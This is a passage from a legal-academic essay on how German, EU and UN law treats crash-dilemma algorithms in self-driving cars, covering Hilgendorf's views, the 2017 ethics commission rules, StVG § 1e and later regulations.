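Like Schuster, Wörner denies the programmer an excuse, because code is not written under pressure. Hilgendorf can accept this, because a programmer who acted neither intentionally nor negligently does not need an excuse. But if a court did find intent, the programmer would have no defence left. *Otonom Sürüş Sistemlerindeki İkilem Hallerinde Zorunluluk Halinin Uygulanabilirliği* (Abanoz Öztürk, 2025), which compares German and Turkish law, suggests, however, that supra-legal necessity may offer a solution when the potential victims share a danger. It is hard to see how, since the victims' shared danger does not put the programmer under any pressure.

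### The neglected conditions of § 34

The conditions of justifying necessity that Mitsch says the debate neglects also make it harder to justify the programmer's act:

- **Present danger:** nobody is in danger while the programmer is writing the code. For the people the car will steer towards, his work even creates the danger.
- **No other way to avert it:** everyone involved could avoid the danger by keeping self-driving cars off the road. Mitsch does not want that, but he asks for an explanation of why it does not count as an alternative.
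- **Appropriate means:** some sacrifices are intolerable even if the interest saved is greater. The textbook example is taking blood from someone by force to save a life. Mitsch asks whether injuring a pedestrian to save the passengers could fail for the same reason.
- **Awareness of the danger:** a person normally has to perceive the emergency he is responding to, whereas a programmer only imagines possible ones.

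None of this counts against Hilgendorf's account, because he already denies that § 34 justifies the killing. Mitsch's point about what a car can perceive is more of a challenge. A mother might signal that the car should hit her instead of her four-year-old child. A human driver could recognize the signal, and Mitsch thinks her consent combined with necessity could justify killing her. A car would probably not recognize it, and would also have trouble distinguishing a robber with a gun from a police officer making an arrest.

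Hilgendorf's rules do not cover consent or attackers, so a car that followed them could make the wrong choice. He can reply that a manufacturer is not negligent for failing to do what no available technology can do. Mitsch himself thinks accepted risk rightly explains why self-driving cars are permissible. But Hilgendorf's reply protects manufacturers only until cars can recognise signs of consent or of an attack.

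### Passengers, a pillar and a truck of explosives

Hilgendorf says manufacturers must program cars to protect their occupants "under all circumstances", although he makes an exception for symmetrical risk communities. Suppose a car is heading for several people on the road and can save them only by driving into a concrete pillar. He thinks the car has no duty to hit the pillar, even if doing so would save more people than it killed. The passengers are safe unless the car turns, so they are in the same position as D. He adds that it would be unreasonable to make manufacturers install "self-destruction mechanisms", or to make buyers use cars that have them.

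D is a bystander, while the passengers are using the machine that creates the danger. Hilgendorf does not discuss whether this gives the passengers a reason to accept more risk. Mitsch's comparison with taxi passengers helps Hilgendorf, because we do not usually hold them responsible for how the taxi moves.

However, Hilgendorf states the rule too broadly. He says that occupants need not accept injury or death, but a modern car might hit the pillar and leave them with only bruises. Letting several people die to prevent bruises would be absurd, and § 34 would readily justify causing them. When he explains the ban on offsetting lives, Hilgendorf says only that nobody must accept death or serious bodily harm for others. He should apply the same limit to the car's occupants.

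"Under all circumstances" also cannot mean that a car may kill a pedestrian to save its passengers, because that would contradict Hilgendorf's rule against endangering people who were safe. Wörner says more clearly that anyone who chooses a self-driving car agrees that it may not sacrifice uninvolved people for its occupants.

In Hilgendorf's other example, a car is speeding towards a broken-down truck full of explosives. A collision would kill the three people in the truck and the driver of an oncoming vehicle. He says the car must try to swerve, even if this seriously endangers its own occupants, because everyone belongs to a symmetrical risk community. He does not list the car's occupants among those the explosion would kill, but his reasoning makes sense only if they are in danger too.

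The two verdicts are consistent, because the passengers in the pillar case are safe until the car turns, while those in the truck case are already in danger. But the truck case is an easy one. If the explosion would almost certainly kill the passengers, swerving gives them a better chance of survival, so even a car programmed only to protect them would swerve.

The limits of the exception are unclear in a harder version of the case. Suppose a collision would expose a passenger and four other people each to an 80% risk of death, while swerving would certainly kill the passenger and save the others. The expected number of deaths is four if the car goes straight and one if it swerves. All five people face the same danger, so by the principle of the lesser evil the car should swerve. But the passenger would lose his 20% chance of survival, and Hilgendorf also says that manufacturers have no duty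 to build cars that sacrifice their own passengers. He does not say which rule takes precedence. The second rule fits better with his premise that the law may not oblige anyone to die for others.

### State approval of crash algorithms

Accepted risk requires someone to decide which risks are acceptable. In *Offene Fragen autonomes Fahren*, Geisberger discusses a fatal accident in which a car with a lane-keeping assistant entered a town without braking. He asks how to measure an accepted risk when a system endangers uninvolved people, and who decides.

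Hilgendorf's answer is public debate, informed by research on how likely the harm is, how serious it could be, and whether anyone could prevent or reverse it. He admits that habit and prejudice also affect what people accept, as in the different treatment of alcohol and cannabis. He then suggests an "algorithm seal of technical approval". A state authority, working under the usual safeguards of the rule of law, would have to approve a collision avoidance system before the manufacturer could sell it. He also mentions certification as a possibility.

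This would be better than leaving each company to decide for itself and waiting for a criminal court to judge the result. Manufacturers would know the requirements in advance, and the public could see what rules the cars follow. But approval could not make a killing lawful, and by Hilgendorf's standard for technical rules, it should not count as proof that the manufacturer took enough care.

It would also involve the state in choosing victims, because an authority would approve a program that steers towards one child instead of two. That is hard to reconcile with the Federal Constitutional Court's aircraft ruling. Hilgendorf could reply that the authority approves the overall risk of a system, as it does with ordinary cars, and does not authorise any particular death. This reply is easier to accept for brakes and sensors than for an instruction about which people to hit.

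## Did the ethics commission and the German legislature follow him?

Hilgendorf proposed that an authority approve crash algorithms, and such an authority needs a standard to judge them by. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving, and in 2021 parliament passed an act on self-driving cars that builds on the commission's report. The report and the act both require cars to put people before property and to ignore age and sex, as Hilgendorf does. The commission could not agree on whether a car should hit fewer people to spare a larger number, and the act has no express rule on this.

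The Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren (2017) began work in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the head of a consumer association and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Hilgendorf led one of its five working groups, the one on unavoidable harm.

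Like his chapter, the commission's report compares collision avoidance systems with airbags and seat belts, classifies every killing by such a system as a wrong, and does not hold a manufacturer responsible if it has done everything reasonable. But the commission wrote the report collectively, so these similarities do not show that he wrote those parts. The report's footnote on dilemmas cites his chapter alongside work by Nida-Rümelin and Hevelke, who would let a car minimise injuries. Nida-Rümelin addressed the commission in person.

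### The commission's rules

The commission adopted twenty rules. Rule 5 requires manufacturers to prevent dilemma situations, for example by limiting where the cars may drive and improving sensors and brakes. Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. The members saw that following Rule 7 could still hurt people later, if a car damaged a tanker or a power grid. They adopted it anyway, since engineers can implement it and it works in most cases.

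Rule 8 covers choices between one life and another. These depend on the actual situation, including how the people in it behave, so the commission thought nobody could standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Like Hilgendorf, it held that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may be excused. A court judges this afterwards from the particular circumstances, and a programmer cannot simply turn that judgment into a general instruction.

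The warning about programming gives engineers no instructions, though, and the car will still do something when the brakes fail. Hilgendorf's remark that deciding not to decide is also a decision applies to Rule 8 as well.

Rule 9 comes closest to a crash algorithm. It prohibits distinguishing between people by personal characteristics such as age, sex or physical and mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not.

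The commission argued that a ban on offsetting victims is consistent with permission to reduce their number, although the two look contradictory. When a car is programmed, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers every road user's risk to the same degree is also in the interest of the people it later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone in advance although it harms a few. On this reasoning, a program that lowers everyone's risk equally could be compatible with the constitutional protection of dignity.

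The commission then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, rightly finds this confusing. If the program is justified because it is in everyone's interest beforehand, it is unclear why that justification no longer applies when the program selects a victim.

In the next paragraph of its report, the commission wrote that when several people are already in immediate danger, and the only question is how many of them to save, it seems defensible to require the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people. This is close to Hilgendorf's symmetrical risk community. However, the members wrote that they had not finished this discussion satisfactorily or reached full agreement, and they recommended further research. According to Hilgendorf, they also discussed the three children who run in front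 of a car but reached no final answer, although this is the case in which he is most confident that a car should count lives.

Kirchmair applies the unfinished passage to a case that the lawyer Josef Kohler published in 1915, in which a driver is about to kill three people but could steer to hit only one or two. Kohler thought the driver should certainly not be punished. Kirchmair warns against treating this as an instruction for programmers, because Kohler was asking how to judge one person after the event, while a legislature has to set a rule for everyone beforehand.

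### Uninvolved people and people who were safe

Rule 9 protects people who are not involved in creating traffic risks, whereas Hilgendorf would protect people who were not already in danger. D meets Hilgendorf's criterion because he was at the roadside, out of the car's way. He probably also counts as uninvolved under Rule 9, although he had been in an accident moments earlier.

Suppose a car with failed brakes is heading for three pedestrians on a crossing while a cyclist rides safely in the next lane. Under Hilgendorf's test, the car may not swerve into the cyclist. Under Rule 9, the answer depends on what "involved" means, which the rule does not define. The cyclist is involved in the broad sense that cyclists help to create traffic risks, since they sometimes injure people, but not in the narrow sense of having helped to cause this emergency. The commission's ban on offsetting would probably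 protect her anyway, because its possible exception covers only people who are already in immediate danger.

The tests can also diverge the other way. Suppose the car is skidding towards a pedestrian on the pavement and can miss him only by steering back onto the road, where it would kill a motorcyclist. The motorcyclist was safe, so on Hilgendorf's view the car must hit the pedestrian. On the broad reading of Rule 9, the pedestrian has the better claim because he had stayed out of traffic. That answer seems more attractive, and it fits the idea that people should know where they are safe from cars. But the motorcyclist would then die because of a danger she did not cause, and the commission elsewhere rejects any duty to sacrifice oneself for others.

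The car's own passengers are harder to classify, because they are involved in creating the risk but may be in no danger until the car turns. The commission imagined a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead, where a human driver could choose to go over the cliff or hit the children. The members disliked the idea of a programmer making that choice for the person inside, and held that users do not automatically rank below uninvolved people. Under Rule 9, however, users still may not sacrifice uninvolved people. How the rule applies in this example seems to depend on whether children playing in the road count as uninvolved.

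### The act of 2021

The German act added § 1e to the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG). Under § 1e(2) no. 2, in Kirchmair's translation, a car with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests if harm to one or another is unavoidable, with human life having the highest priority;
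- does not provide for further weighting by personal characteristics if harm to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes.

Kirchmair shows that parliament adopted only some of the commission's rules. The act gives priority to human life and bans the use of personal characteristics. It does not ban offsetting lives or require saving the larger group, and it omits the sentence about uninvolved people. He suspects that the legislature held back because the commission had been divided, and he thinks this leaves the decision to manufacturers.

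In *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, Hessel (2021) warned the Bundestag's transport committee that the provision did not do justice to the ethical problems. He wanted a much clearer rule, closer to the commission's and to what the technology can do. The bill still became law almost unchanged.

The words "avoid and reduce harm" could be read as requiring the car to minimise deaths, since two deaths are more harm than one. That reading would support Hilgendorf on the three children, but it would also require the car to swerve in the roadside case and kill D. If the words do not require minimising deaths, D is safer, but the act gives no support for steering towards the one child. To reach both of Hilgendorf's answers, a court would have to add his distinction between people who were in danger and people who were not.

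In the lecture slides *Verkehrssicherheit und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), Rostalski, a professor of criminal law in Cologne, gives the StVG the reading that is worse for D, under which a car may redirect harm onto uninvolved people and take the number of lives into account. She objects that this conflicts with an individualistic conception of the state. She also cites the maxim *casum sentit dominus*, which means that an accidental loss stays with the person it strikes. The danger struck A, B and C, so by this principle nobody may pass it on to D. Hilgendorf reaches the same conclusion, and her first objection is close to his argument from dignity.

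Her reading goes a little too far. The act does not forbid such a swerve, but the swerve must still be lawful under the Criminal Code and the constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court's aircraft ruling also gives judges a good reason to read "reduce harm" narrowly. (Kirchmair is not quite consistent here either. He writes at one point that the act rejects "utilitarian" solutions, after showing that it has no rule on them.) But she is right about a practical problem, because the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues the operating permits for these cars, and § 1e gives it no express ground for refusing a permit to a car that would swerve into D.

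Under a decree of June 2022, if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other road users or uninvolved third parties, it may not rank the protection of those people below that of the occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule", because it was a response to a statement by a Mercedes official. The rule covers both groups, so it protects a cyclist in the next lane as much as someone on the pavement.

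The decree is hard to reconcile with Hilgendorf's demand that manufacturers protect occupants "under all circumstances", since it no longer allows a car to favor its passengers just because they are its passengers. His verdict on the concrete pillar may still hold, because he can argue that the passengers were safe until the car turned. But the decree does not state that this matters, and equal rank alone does not determine whether the car should hit the pillar.

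### How large is the group that shares the danger?

Hilgendorf's later writing on these questions includes a 2018 article in the criminal law journal ZStW on the ban on offsetting lives and a 2021 overview of the draft act in the *JuristenZeitung*. Kirchmair cites a 2015 text of his in support of counting lives. In it, Hilgendorf already argued for degrees of wrong, and doubted that lawyers could go on treating one life as equal to any number of lives once such decisions had to be made in practice.

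Kirchmair goes further. He argues that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, neither prohibits nor requires a program that saves the larger group. A state still has to choose, because leaving the matter to manufacturers also affects who dies. He suggests treating all road users as one community of danger and, like Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, judging a program by their interests before any accident happens. This standard favours saving the larger group.

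This changes the roadside case completely, because Kirchmair's risk community includes D and Hilgendorf's does not. Kirchmair complains that Hilgendorf gave no further reasons when he denied in 2015 that road traffic forms such a community. The complaint is fair, although Hilgendorf could have pointed to the unequal risks of pedestrians and drivers.

Kirchmair also thinks the hijacked aircraft is a poor model for car crashes, because a car usually compares probabilities of harm and does not choose a certain death. He points to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, which accepted the use of a dangerous gas partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. The judgment supports a swerve that exposes D to a small risk more than one that will almost certainly kill D. As Kirchmair concedes, the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered.

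### European and international rules

The EU's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex) resemble the German ones. In an emergency, the car must avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. It may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put the protection of people outside the car below that of its occupants. The rules don't cover whether it may take into account the number of people at risk or endanger people who were safe.

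Another sentence says that the car's strategy should take into account how vulnerable the road users are. That could favour steering away from a cyclist and towards an occupied car in the next lane, whose driver is better protected but was in no danger. Hilgendorf would object to that. The sentence also raises again the problem of accident statistics that differ by age and sex.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the emergency provisions. It mainly adds requirements for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. Such a car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, so the amendment does not need a rule on whom to hit.

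In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new UN Regulation as number 185. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of a related global technical regulation, under which the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity" if a collision is unavoidable. This rule works well for a car that can only brake harder, but it helps a car that must choose between two paths only if "severity" includes the number of victims.

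An older UN rule, Regulation 157, is more specific. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which still need a human to take over on request. Hölzer (2025) explains in *Enter Technico* that a car with such a system may swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not cause a collision with another road user in its predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably. The second condition protects the cyclist, however many people are in front of the car, and would presumably protect D as well.

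The same condition is a problem for Hilgendorf in the case of the three children. Steering left means hitting a child, so on a literal reading the car would have to brake in a straight line and hit all three. On a more sensible reading, the swerve does not "cause" this collision, because the car would have hit that child anyway. But that reading does not help at a fork, where the person on the left would have survived if the car had gone right.

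### Braking instead of choosing

Hölzer, a doctoral researcher in Hamburg who also works for Mercedes-Benz, wants braking to be the default in every crash. He notes that the literature concentrates on trolley cases, in which the outcomes are certain and the car only has to distribute the harm. Real cars cannot always detect how many people are in front of them, let alone predict how badly each would be hurt. Swerving adds uncertainty because other drivers may react unpredictably and the car may lose its grip off the road.

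In the roadside case, Hölzer's rule has the same result as Hilgendorf's, but for a different reason. Hölzer's reason depends on the limits of current technology and would weaken as sensors improve, whereas Hilgendorf would protect D even from a car that could predict everything.

Hölzer makes his case in a review of *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair. They recommend that cars reduce risk, save the greatest number, obey traffic rules, and minimize active interference and deliberate killing. These aims conflict in the roadside case, where saving the greatest number requires the car to interfere and kill D.

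Paulo and Kirchmair rely partly on public opinion. They call the preference for saving the larger group perhaps the most important finding of their book, and report that 81.6% of participants in one study kept it even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks the book reversed the figures, and that 81.6% chose equal treatment while only 17.9% chose to save more lives. If he is right, public support for saving the larger group is much weaker than they suggest. Kirchmair's 2023 article cites the same study for the same claim, so the correction would also affect his case against the German act.
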